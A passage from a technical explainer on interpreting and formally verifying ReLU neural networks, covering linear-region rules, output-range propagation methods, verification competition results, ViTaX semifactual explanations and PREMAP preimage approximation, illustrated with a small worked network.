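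The same algorithm gives a different rule at q = (0.7, 0.1), which is also in class A. Only h1 is on at q, and the rule is x1 − x2 > 0.5, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.

### Answering "why not"

A user may also want to know why the network did not choose some other class. The algorithm of Woods and colleagues for this question first looks in the input's own polytope and then searches outwards:

1. Build the polytope around the input from its activation pattern.
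2. Add the inequalities that would make the other class win, and use a linear program to check whether any point satisfies them all.
3. If one does, return the inequality that compares the two scores. The network rejected the other class because this inequality holds at the input.
4. If none does, switch one unit in the pattern from on to off or from off to on, and check the resulting polytope for the other class. Try every pattern that differs in one unit, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on.
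5. Stop at the first polytope that contains the other class, and return the inequalities of the units that differ.

At p, the answer to "why not B?" comes from the polytope containing p, the right triangle. The part of this triangle to the left of x1 = 0.75 belongs to class B, so the algorithm returns 2x1 − 1.5 > 0. At p, 2x1 − 1.5 equals 0.3, which is the margin of A over B.

The algorithm has to search when it explains a point such as r = (0.2, 0.5), which is in the left triangle, where both units are off. Score A is 0 throughout this triangle, so no point in it belongs to class A. If the algorithm switches h1 on first, it reaches the bottom triangle, finds class A there, and answers that r is not in A because x1 ≤ x2. If it switches h2 on first, it finds class A in the top triangle and gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1 as the reason instead. The explanation therefore depends on the order in which the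 algorithm tries the units.

The user can't learn how to get class A from either answer. The point (0.3, 0.1) satisfies x1 > x2 but is still in class B. The search can also stop before it reaches the nearest example of the other class. The nearest boundary point to r is (0.75, 0.5), which is 0.55 away. It lies in the right triangle, where both units are in a different state than at r. The algorithm checks the bottom and top triangles first because only one unit differs there, but their nearest boundary points are about 0.57 away.

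The number of units that differ between two polytopes can undercount the borders between them. Gaines and Bi point out that a path from one polytope to another may have to cross the same unit's bent line several times. They recommend measuring the shortest route from polytope to polytope instead.

The number of patterns to check can grow quickly. With 100 hidden units, 100 patterns differ from the starting one in one unit, 4,950 in two and 161,700 in three. Many of these patterns correspond to no input. In the worst case, the search checks all 2^n patterns of a network with n units. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner because it needs to find only one polytope with the other class, but they report no experiments testing this.

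They contrast their search with PICE, a method by Villani and colleagues for generating counterfactual explanations. These explanations describe how an input would have to change for the network to give a different answer. PICE first computes all of a network's polytopes, which makes its explanations exact but is rarely feasible, even for small networks. A faster version gives approximate explanations and a lower bound on the probability that they are accurate.

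### Decision trees and single formulas

A program can combine all the rules into one structure instead of giving a separate rule for each input. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) convert a ReLU network into a typed affine decision structure, which works like a decision tree. Each internal node tests one unit's inequality, and each leaf holds an affine formula. The tests on the path to a leaf are the inequalities of one polytope.

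For the worked network, the structure first tests whether x1 > x2 and then, on both branches, whether x1 + x2 > 1. The four leaves hold the formulas 0, x1 − x2, x1 + x2 − 1 and 2x1 − 1. To return a class instead of a score, the structure also compares the leaf's formula with 0.5, except at the leaf with the formula 0, where the class is always B. Schlüter and colleagues remove any test whose result follows from earlier ones and merge parts of the structure that compute the same thing.

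Subtracting one network's structure from another's gives a third structure that shows exactly where the two networks differ and by how much. It equals 0 everywhere if the networks compute the same function. For example, if someone rescales the weights of h1 without changing any score, every leaf of the difference holds 0. In the worst case, the size of a structure grows exponentially with the size of the network.

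Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, also build an exact decision tree, using linear programs to discard branches that no input can reach. They then find the largest box that fits inside each polytope. For the polytope in the rule for p, this box is 0.75 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.75, which covers two-thirds of the area. A reader can check each feature separately, and every point inside the box belongs to the polytope, whereas the boxes that Melnik and Pollack drew around regions may include points outside those regions.

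Logemann and Veith applied their method to a network that uses voltages measured at ten points in a power grid to control a solar inverter. Within the range of voltages considered, the tree had only two polytopes, and nearly all the simulated inputs fell into the same one. Two linear formulas, one for active and one for reactive power, therefore described almost everything the controller did. In the formula for reactive power, the voltage at the inverter's connection point had the largest weight. The researchers took this as a sign that the controller had learned to identify its own location. The evidence is thin, because that weight was 0.019 and two other points had weights of 0.018.

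*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3, a method that computes the exact affine function the network applies to each input. Re3 also computes how much each feature contributes to the score and probability of the predicted class, and uses activation patterns to group inputs that share an affine function.

The groups are more useful for some networks and datasets than for others. Barua and colleagues trained a network with 28 hidden units to recognize spam emails, and the training emails fell into 1,981 regions. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. On handwritten digits, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one per image. A rule that applies to a single image is still correct, but it doesn't describe how the network treats other images.

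Re3 also estimates how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. It divides each unit's weighted sum plus bias by the length of that unit's weight vector and takes the smallest quotient. For a unit in the first layer, the quotient is the true distance to the unit's cut. For a deeper unit, it is a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs, which may differ from the distance in the input space. If the earlier layers stretch distances tenfold, a unit that appears to be 0.1 away can switch after the input changes by 0.01. The formula is exact at the input itself, but in a network with more than one hidden layer, it may stop applying before the input has moved the estimated distance.

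### How many polytopes a network has

Each of n hidden units can be on or off, so Montúfar and colleagues give 2^n as an upper limit on the number of linear regions. They also show that a deep network can have far more regions than a single layer with the same number of units. Their construction uses folding functions such as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. This folds the interval in half, so whatever the next layer does to the folded interval happens twice in the original one. Ten such layers use 20 units and cut the interval into 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21.

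A network with two inputs and a single layer of 24 units has at most 301 regions. With the same units split equally among three layers, some choice of weights gives at least 9,472 regions, by a theorem of Montúfar and colleagues.

Ordinary networks rarely come close to such numbers. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* proves a limit on the average number of regions in a given volume for networks with random weights, under certain conditions on the weights and biases, and this limit does not depend on depth. For n units and d inputs, with n much larger than d, a less formal version of the argument gives an average total of at most about n^d/d!, which is 288 for 24 units and two inputs.

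A network has many regions only if a typical unit switches on and off many times across the input space, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights. Such weights seldom arise at random or through training. The same work tracked networks as they learned to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through two training images and the origin. The count started at about n²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

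*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) offers another explanation, which is that training adjusts weights in small steps that cannot directly increase the number of regions. The paper proposes a form of pretraining that forces a network to start with exponentially many regions.

Gaines and Bi counted every polytope in small networks trained to separate clusters of points. The average counts are close to n^d/d!, even though that formula comes from an argument about random weights.

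| Hidden layers of 16 units | n^d/d!, 4 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs | n^d/d!, 5 inputs | Counted, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,731 | 2,517 | 8,738 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 43,691 | 42,243 | 279,620 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 221,184 | 223,000 | 2.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 699,051 | 624,000 | 8.9 million | 5.0 million |

The largest of these networks has 64 units, which allow about 18 quintillion patterns. Five million is a tiny fraction of that, but still far too many rules for anyone to read. Adding a fifth input to the four-layer network multiplied the count by eight. The theorem is little help for image classifiers, because the proven limit goes back to 2^n when a network has fewer units than inputs, as with 300 hidden units and 784 inputs.

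#### Listing them all

To list the polytopes, Gaines and Bi move from neighbor to neighbor, as AffineLens does. At each polytope, they solve one linear program per unit to check whether switching that unit leads to a neighboring polytope. This avoids the empty patterns that slow down the "why not" search, but it requires more than 300 million linear programs for the network with 5 million polytopes.

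Gaines and Bi could not list every polytope for a network with 128 units that predicted house prices from eight inputs. They stopped after 8 million. The estimate n^d/d!, where n is the number of units and d the number of inputs, suggests that the total is nearer 1.8 trillion. Woods and colleagues cite a parallel program that can list every polytope for networks with thousands of units, but note that most modern networks are at least ten times larger.

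The polytopes are at least close together. In the network with 5 million, getting from any polytope to any other requires crossing at most about 71 borders. Gaines and Bi prove an upper limit on this number that depends on the network's width and depth but not on the number of inputs. A "why not" search in such a network therefore never has to go very far, although it may have to examine many polytopes along the way.

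### Making the rules readable

Woods and colleagues conclude that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because the inequalities are numerous and complex. They attribute the number partly to the size of the network, since every unit adds an inequality. Once the redundant inequalities are deleted, each one left corresponds to a side of the linear region, and Gaines and Bi's limit on the average number of sides is twice the number of inputs, however many units the network has. With 13 medical measurements as inputs, the average region has at most 26 sides, but each side can involve all 13 measurements, so a list of 26 inequalities may contain 338 coefficients.

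The rules for inputs people ask about may be even longer. In networks for house prices, handwritten digits and color photographs, Gaines and Bi found that polytopes containing training data tended to have more sides than this limit on the average number.

Woods and colleagues suggest making networks sparse by setting many of their weights to zero, so that each inequality involves fewer inputs. Chu and colleagues' clothing experiments support this idea. Their non-negative, sparse network for coats and pullovers classified 86.7% of test images correctly, compared with 86.8% for the unrestricted network. Its coefficients clearly highlighted the collar and chest of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. These networks had ten hidden units, so the results don't show how much accuracy a large network would lose.

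Another suggestion is to list the corners of a polytope and report the smallest and largest value of each input. For q, this gives x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.25. These ranges are easy to read, but they no longer guarantee the class. For example, the point (0.55, 0.2) lies within both ranges but belongs to class B.

Woods and colleagues warn that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and they give 2^D as the maximum for D inputs. The number can exceed 2^D, because a polygon in two dimensions can have any number of corners, and region B in the worked network has six. The ranges can be found without the corners by solving two linear programs for each input, one for its smallest value and one for its largest.

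Woods and colleagues also propose reducing the number of inputs, for instance with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with fewer weighted combinations of them. This shortens every inequality, but a reader then has to work out what each combination means. Control systems often have few inputs already, so they suit this kind of explanation better than image classifiers do. Woods and colleagues have not yet tried their explanations on users or regulators, and they name shipping as one field where such feedback is necessary.

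## Sending a set of inputs through the network to get output ranges

When a network has trillions of polytopes, too many to list, a program can instead take one set of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and compute an over-approximation of its reachable set. This is a simple shape that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. The shape's lowest and highest values for each score give that score's output range. These ranges can be enough to prove that the network gives the same answer for the whole set.

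The program moves the shape through the network one layer at a time, as SyReNN does with polygons, but gives up some accuracy so that all the features can vary. The size of the error depends mostly on how well the shape represents the relationships between units that depend on the same inputs.

### Intervals

The simplest method stores two numbers for each unit, its lowest and highest possible values. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the program uses the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. ReLU then changes any negative value to 0.

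Suppose each feature of the test point p = (0.9, 0.5) may change by up to 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worked network:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and 1.0 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6.
- Both hidden units stay on, so score A, their sum, lies between 0.4 and 1.2.

Score B is 0.5, which falls inside the range calculated for score A, so the calculation doesn't determine which class has the higher score. A's true range is narrower. Score A equals 2x1 − 1 everywhere in this box, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the network always predicts A.

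The value 0.4 could only occur if x2 were 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second. When the network adds the two units, x2 cancels, but the program has already reduced each unit to a pair of numbers, losing track of how the unit depends on x2. ReLU causes none of this error because neither unit switches.

### Reading the ranges as bars

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* shows each class's output range as a bar from the lowest score to the highest. If the bottom of one bar is above the top of every other bar, the network predicts that class for every input in the set. This holds even if the bars are longer than the true ranges, because each bar still contains every score that can occur for its class.

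Overlapping bars do not show whether the answer changes within a box. For example, the interval method gives score A a lower end of 0.4 in the box around p, where the answer never changes. It gives the same lower end in a box of the same size around q = (0.7, 0.1), where the answer does change, because score A is actually 0.4 at (0.6, 0.2).

The ranges of two scores can overlap even when each range is exact and one score is always higher. Suppose we add x1 to both scores of the worked network. No answer changes, but in the box around p score A now runs from 1.4 to 2.0 and score B from 1.3 to 1.5. B reaches 1.5 only when x1 is 1.0, and A is then 2.0. A program can avoid this problem by computing the range of A minus B, which here runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so A is higher throughout the box.

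### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs by writing every unit in terms of the same few variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. For the box around p, we can write x1 = 0.9 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1b. The program stores the constants and the coefficients of a and b. A linear layer multiplies and adds them, which causes no error:

- h1 = 0.4 + 0.1a − 0.1b
- h2 = 0.4 + 0.1a + 0.1b
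- score A = 0.8 + 0.2a

The variable b cancels, and score A runs from 0.6 to 1.0. This whole range is above 0.5, which proves that the answer is A throughout the box.

Zonotopes become inexact at a ReLU unit that may be on or off within the set. In the box of radius 0.1 around the point s = (0.9, 0.2), the first unit stays on, but the second unit's weighted sum plus bias, z = x1 + x2 − 1, runs from −0.1 to 0.3. ReLU(z) is not affine on that range, so the program encloses it between two parallel lines. If z runs from l to u, both lines have slope u/(u − l), which is 0.75 here. The lower line is 0.75z and the upper one is 0.75z + 0.075.

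The program takes the line halfway between them and adds a new variable c for the position within the band, so h2 = 0.75z + 0.0375 + 0.0375c. Score A then becomes 0.8125 + 0.175a − 0.025b + 0.0375c, which runs from 0.575 to 1.05. The true range is again 0.6 to 1.0. The band includes some impossible values, such as negative outputs of a ReLU unit, but the result still proves that the answer is A. For this box, the interval method gives a range of 0.5 to 1.2, which touches score B, so the proof fails.

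### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope with added linear inequalities that its variables must satisfy. A linear layer changes the constants and coefficients as before and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The smallest and largest scores that the inequalities allow give the output range, and finding them usually takes two linear programs.

An exact star-set method splits the set in two at every undecided unit. In the box around s, one star covers the inputs where x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and its formula for score A is 2x1 − 1. The other covers the inputs where x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and its formula is x1 − x2. Score A ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 on the first star and from 0.6 to 0.8 on the second. Together the stars give the true range, but their number can double at every undecided unit, because the method in effect lists all the linear regions that the box touches.

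An approximate version keeps one star and treats the unit's output h as a new variable constrained by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.75z + 0.075. These inequalities describe a triangle, which fits ReLU more closely than the zonotope's band. The range for s becomes 0.6 to 1.05. Only the upper end is too high, because h can now lie above the true value of ReLU(z).

### Linear bounds

Linear-bound propagation stores two affine formulas for each unit, one that never exceeds the unit's value and one that never falls below it. To find a lower bound on the score, the program works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower formula and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper formula, until only the inputs remain. The resulting formula is easy to minimize over a box, because each feature takes one end of its interval.

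For an undecided unit, the upper formula is the top side of the triangle, 0.75z + 0.075 in the example. The lower formula can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the computed minimum of score A in the box around s is 0.5, which proves nothing, while α = 1 gives 0.6. The method loses precision because it uses only one lower line per unit, whereas the star set keeps both lower sides of the triangle.

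α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on linear bounds, chooses these slopes by gradient ascent, an automatic search that improves them in small steps. It won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Linear bounds need no linear programs and run well on graphics cards.

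| Method | What it stores | Score A around p | Score A around s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers per unit | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Zonotope | one formula per unit in shared variables | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.575 to 1.05 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | two formulas per unit | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.05 |
| Approximate star set | formulas and inequalities | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.05 |
| Exact star sets | one star for each linear region | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

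### Splitting the set

The errors in this table come from a single hidden layer. In a deep network, each layer starts from the enlarged shape that the previous layer produced, so the errors build up. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, call this the wrapping effect and note that it grows with the size of the input set. Splitting the input set into pieces and sending each through the network separately can therefore give tighter ranges.

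If we cut the box around p into three strips along x2, intervals alone give score A a lower end of about 0.53 in each strip, which is enough for a proof. This takes little computation with two features, but cutting every feature of a 784-pixel image in half would produce 2^784 boxes.

For some networks, the program only has to follow the edge of the input set. This works if the network is continuous, has as many outputs as inputs, and never sends two different inputs in the set to the same output, because the edge of the input set then maps onto the edge of the reachable set. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs in which 400 pieces of the edge replace 10,000 boxes. ReLU networks often don't meet these conditions. The worked network, for instance, sends a whole triangle of inputs to the same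 pair of scores.

The strongest verifiers usually split on units as well as inputs. They pick an undecided unit and recompute the bounds twice, once with the unit on and once with it off. This method, called branch and bound, stops splitting a case once the bounds settle it, so it may need far fewer cases than there are linear regions in the set.

The competition results show how much splitting adds. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. α,β-CROWN, which combines similar bounds with branch and bound, proved all 139.

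### How hard verification is, and how far it has come

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output from a given set of inputs is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this connection by turning logic problems into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Subtracting the outputs of all such units from 1 gives a score that reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Further units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that determines whether the score can reach 1 therefore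 solves the formula.

The benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many useful cases are easier.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, proving that the property holds in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The competition has also grown, from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026.

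| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The transformer benchmark lets every pixel change slightly, and its organizers had already removed the images that basic linear bounds could handle. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. On another benchmark of traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1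 and −1, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45.

A faulty verification tool can report a false proof. The competition penalizes a tool that reports a proof when another tool finds a valid counterexample, but a false proof goes undetected if no counterexample is found. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other entry. That benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so this check could easily miss a false proof there. ACT received penalties for ten results on other benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

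### ViTaX: asking about one dangerous class

Some mistakes matter more than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* gives the example of a network that correctly recognizes a stop sign. The nearest decision boundary is with "no passing", but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h limit would be much more dangerous. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class and then follows these steps:

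1. Compute how strongly the dangerous class's score responds to each input feature, using the gradient, and rank the features from most to least sensitive.
2. Take a group of features from the top of the ranking. Let each one change by up to a chosen amount ε and hold all the others fixed.
3. Use a star-set solver to compute the output ranges.
4. If the bar for the original class is entirely above the bar for the dangerous class, try a larger group. Otherwise, try a smaller one.
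5. Return the largest group that passes.

A binary search finds the largest group of features that passes, using only about ten solver calls for a 784-pixel image. This works because letting another feature vary can only enlarge the reachable set, so once a group fails, every larger group fails too. In an illustration with 16 features, the search tries groups of 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5, in that order. Only the groups of 4 and 5 pass, so the explanation consists of the top five features.

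ViTaX produces what is called a semifactual explanation, a statement of the form "even if these features changed, the answer would not become that class". When the network recognizes a "straight ahead" sign and the dangerous class is "turn right", ViTaX highlights one side of the arrow's shaft, about where the head of a right-turn arrow would be. On handwritten letters, it highlights the gap in an "n" where an "A" would have its crossbar.

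#### Results

The researchers compared ViTaX with VeriX, LIME and Anchors on 100 correctly classified images from each of two data sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). VeriX is a formal method that looks for features that guarantee the network's answer won't change to any other class. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behavior near the input, and Anchors searches for conditions under which the answer almost always stays the same. The researchers adapted LIME and Anchors to return a small set of features that preserves the answer in most random tests.

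Fidelity measures how far the worst-case change to the highlighted features raises the dangerous class's score, as a fraction of the original class's score. It subtracts a penalty for any third class that then scores higher than the dangerous one.

| Method | Fidelity, digits | Features, digits | Seconds, digits | Fidelity, signs | Features, signs | Seconds, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 0.56 | 121 | 12 | 0.78 | 31 | 47 |
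| VeriX | 0.16 | 472 | 700 | 0.10 | 765 | 1,536 |
| LIME (adapted) | 0.09 | 44 | 3 | 0.32 | 47 | 5 |
| Anchors (adapted) | 0.11 | 42 | 4 | 0.57 | 75 | 9 |

ViTaX had the highest fidelity on both data sets and was far faster than VeriX. ViTaX's explanations were the smallest on traffic signs, but LIME and Anchors used fewer features on digits. The fidelity measure favors ViTaX, however, because it is higher when the chosen features raise the dangerous class's score, and ViTaX ranks features by how much they raise that score. VeriX doesn't take a dangerous class into account, so its low fidelity doesn't mean it fails at its own task.

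The researchers also applied ViTaX to handwritten letters (EMNIST) and to TaxiNet, a network that estimates a steering value for a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They showed example explanations for these two but gave no fidelity scores or explanation sizes.

They also tried ViTaX on five digit classifiers that were more complex, the largest with 693,802 parameters. Each explanation took about a minute, but fidelity was at most 0.55. The solver for these networks, CP-Star, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that estimates ranges from sampled inputs. Ladner and colleagues point out that such methods give only probabilistic guarantees, so the explanations for these networks, unlike the earlier ones, are not proofs.

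#### What the guarantee covers

The ranking is a heuristic that determines which group ViTaX returns. It doesn't weaken the guarantee for that group, because the solver checks the group directly.

The worked network shows how much the ranking can matter. Score B is constant, so its gradient is zero for both features and they tie. Suppose a user asks about class B at p, with ε = 0.2. If x2 comes first, ViTaX returns x2, because score A stays at 0.8 while x2 moves from 0.3 to 0.7. If x1 comes first, ViTaX returns nothing, because x1 can fall to 0.7, where score A is only 0.4. Both results are correct, but they give the user very different impressions. The features tie because the ranking measures only what raises the dangerous class's score, not what lowers the original class's score.

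The guarantee also does not cover features outside the group. The researchers tested this by keeping the highlighted features fixed and replacing the rest of the image with content from the dangerous class. On traffic signs, the network did not predict the dangerous class in 70% of trials with ViTaX's features and 93% with VeriX's.

The solver compares only the original class with the dangerous one, so a third class may still win, and the network may stop answering "stop" without answering "60 km/h". In one example, a group of pixels passed the test for a 7 turning into a 9, but the bar for 8 overlapped the bar for 9, so the test did not rule out an 8. ViTaX has an optional condition that requires the dangerous class to outrank all other alternatives, but the researchers left it out of their evaluation because it was often too restrictive. Even that condition only compares the alternatives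 with each other, so excluding the rest still depends on the check that the original class beats the dangerous one.

The size of a group is hard to interpret. The researchers treat a smaller group as a more focused explanation, but it also means that the solver was able to prove less. On the same small digit network, the exact star-set solver returned groups of about 130 features on average, while the approximate one returned 111 and its loosest variant 110. The proof that ViTaX finds the largest possible group assumes an exact solver, but an approximate one can reject a safe group.

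### Which outcomes are possible, but not which inputs cause them

Output ranges are most informative about which mistakes cannot happen. If the whole range for "60 km/h" lies below the range for "stop", no input in the set makes the network choose "60 km/h" over "stop". If the ranges overlap, the mistake may be possible, or the approximation may have made the ranges too wide. Verifiers therefore also search for an actual input that produces the wrong answer, because only such an input proves that the mistake can happen.

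Even exact ranges don't show where in the input set an outcome occurs or how common it is. Over the unit square, score A runs from 0 to 1 and score B is 0.5, so both A and B are possible outcomes. Region A covers 31% of the square, but another network could have the same ranges with a region A confined to one tiny corner.

Some set representations contain more information than the output ranges. An exact star set expresses each output in terms of the original inputs, so the verifier NNV can use it to construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. Linear bounds are also formulas in the inputs, and a program can use them to work backwards from a chosen output.

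## Finding all the inputs that lead to a chosen output

A program can also start from a chosen output, such as the answer A, and look for its preimage, the set of all inputs that produce it. For most networks, practical methods return an under- or over-approximation of the preimage, or boxes that very probably lie almost entirely inside it.

### Exact preimages and their cost

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute exact preimages by starting from a polytope of outputs and undoing the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum is easy to undo because if a layer computes y = Wx + b and its outputs must satisfy Cy ≤ d, its inputs must satisfy CWx ≤ d − Cb, which is another list of linear inequalities. ReLU is harder to undo because an output of 0 could have come from any input of 0 or less. The method must handle each combination of on and off units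 separately, so a layer of n units can turn one polytope into as many as 2^n.

For class A in the worked network (counting ties as A), the program starts from h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 and gets four cases:

- If both units are on, the condition becomes x1 ≥ 0.75.
- If only h1 is on, it becomes x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5.
- If only h2 is on, it becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.
- If both are off, it becomes 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible.

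The three possible cases, together with the inequalities that keep each unit on or off, give the three pieces of region A. A network with k layers of n units can have up to 2^(kn) cases. Forets and Schilling noticed that most of these cases are empty in wide networks, but a program still has to rule them out.

A preimage can show how a network behaves outside its training data. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three units was trained to compute x²/20, using 100 examples with x between −20 and 20, so no example had an output above 20. The preimage of the outputs between 100 and 105, meaning all the inputs that produce them, was two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. On the true parabola, the intervals run from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. The network's curve rose on both sides, but beyond the training data it rose too slowly and was lopsided.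 Finding these intervals by sending sets of inputs forward through the network would have required guessing where to look. The preimage of all outputs of 0 or less was empty, which proves that this network's output is always positive.

Deciding whether a preimage contains any input at all is the same NP-complete problem that verifiers face. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting the inputs in it is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions exist, such as how many choices of true and false satisfy a logic formula, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. In the networks that their proof builds from formulas, each satisfying choice corresponds to exactly one input, so counting the inputs would count the choices. (The researchers count points on a fine grid, since a continuous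 region contains infinitely many.)

### How PREMAP works

PREMAP avoids the exact problem by combining linear bounds with splitting. To find an under-approximation, it takes these steps:

1. Choose a box of inputs, and write the wanted output as linear inequalities on the scores. For class A, the margin of A over B must be at least 0.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on the margin over the box.
3. Keep the half-space where this bound is at least 0. Every input there must have the wanted output.
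4. Use random samples to estimate how much of the true preimage the kept part covers.
5. If it covers too little, take the piece of the box where the most is missing and split it at an undecided unit, with the unit on in one part and off in the other. Compute new bounds for both parts.
6. Stop when the coverage reaches a target, often 90%, and return the kept polytopes.

In the worked network, both hidden units are undecided over the unit square. PREMAP searches for the slopes α of the units' lower lines that give the largest region, and here the best slope is 1 for both. The lower bound on the margin is then (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 = 2x1 − 1.5, which is at least 0 when x1 ≥ 0.75. This strip covers 80% of region A. It misses two small triangles, one at the top of the square and one at the bottom. The bottom triangle contains q = (0.7, 0.1).

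Splitting on h1 cuts the square along the diagonal x1 = x2. Above the diagonal, h1 is 0, so the bound becomes x1 + x2 − 1.5 and recovers the missing triangle at the top. Below the diagonal, h1 is exactly x1 − x2, which the first bound already used, so the bound doesn't improve there. The split raises the coverage to 90%.

All the missing area now lies below the diagonal, so PREMAP splits that half on h2. Where h2 is off, the margin is x1 − x2 − 0.5, which recovers the bottom triangle, including q. The three polytopes together cover 100% of region A.

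An over-approximation uses upper bounds on the margin in the same way. In this example, the first upper bound is x1, which is at least 0 everywhere in the square, so the whole square is kept. Splitting on h1 reduces the kept area from 1 to about 0.67, and splitting both halves on h2 makes the approximation exact.

The linear bounds prove that every input in an under-approximation has the chosen output. We can calculate the coverage exactly for a few triangles, but in larger networks PREMAP estimates it from samples, so it is less certain.

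### PREMAP2

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* introduced PREMAP2, which mainly improves how PREMAP chooses which unit to split. Instead of favoring units that divide its samples evenly, PREMAP2 favors units whose straight-line approximation loosens the bound on the output most, because splitting them removes the most error. It also draws new samples when a piece contains too few, and skips slow bound computations for pieces where no sample has the chosen output.

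PREMAP2 also gives confidence intervals for its volume estimates. It resamples its samples many times and measures how much the estimates vary. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

The researchers compared both versions on networks that control simulated systems. Each run had up to ten minutes to find the inputs that lead to one chosen action, such as firing a moon lander's main engine.

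| Task | Target coverage | PREMAP | Seconds | PREMAP2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 91.5% | 0.9 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 90% | 90.5% | 3.9 | 96.4% | 0.8 |
| Moon landing | 75% | 48.8% | 600 | 75.0% | 30 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75% | 26.6% | 600 | 77.6% | 21 |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 75% | 0% | 600 | 46.5% | 596 |

The test required both versions to split on units, but PREMAP can also split the input box directly. That may work better for the last two tasks, so the table probably understates what the original can do.

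#### Patches on images

A patch attack changes the pixels in one small area of an image, as a sticker on a traffic sign would. PREMAP and PREMAP2 were tested on patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, searching for all the ways of filling a patch that leave the network's answer unchanged. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage in 70% of cases, and PREMAP in 36%. For a fully connected network, the figures were 85% and 50%. Convolutional networks are harder because they have so many units, 28,800 in the first layer alone.

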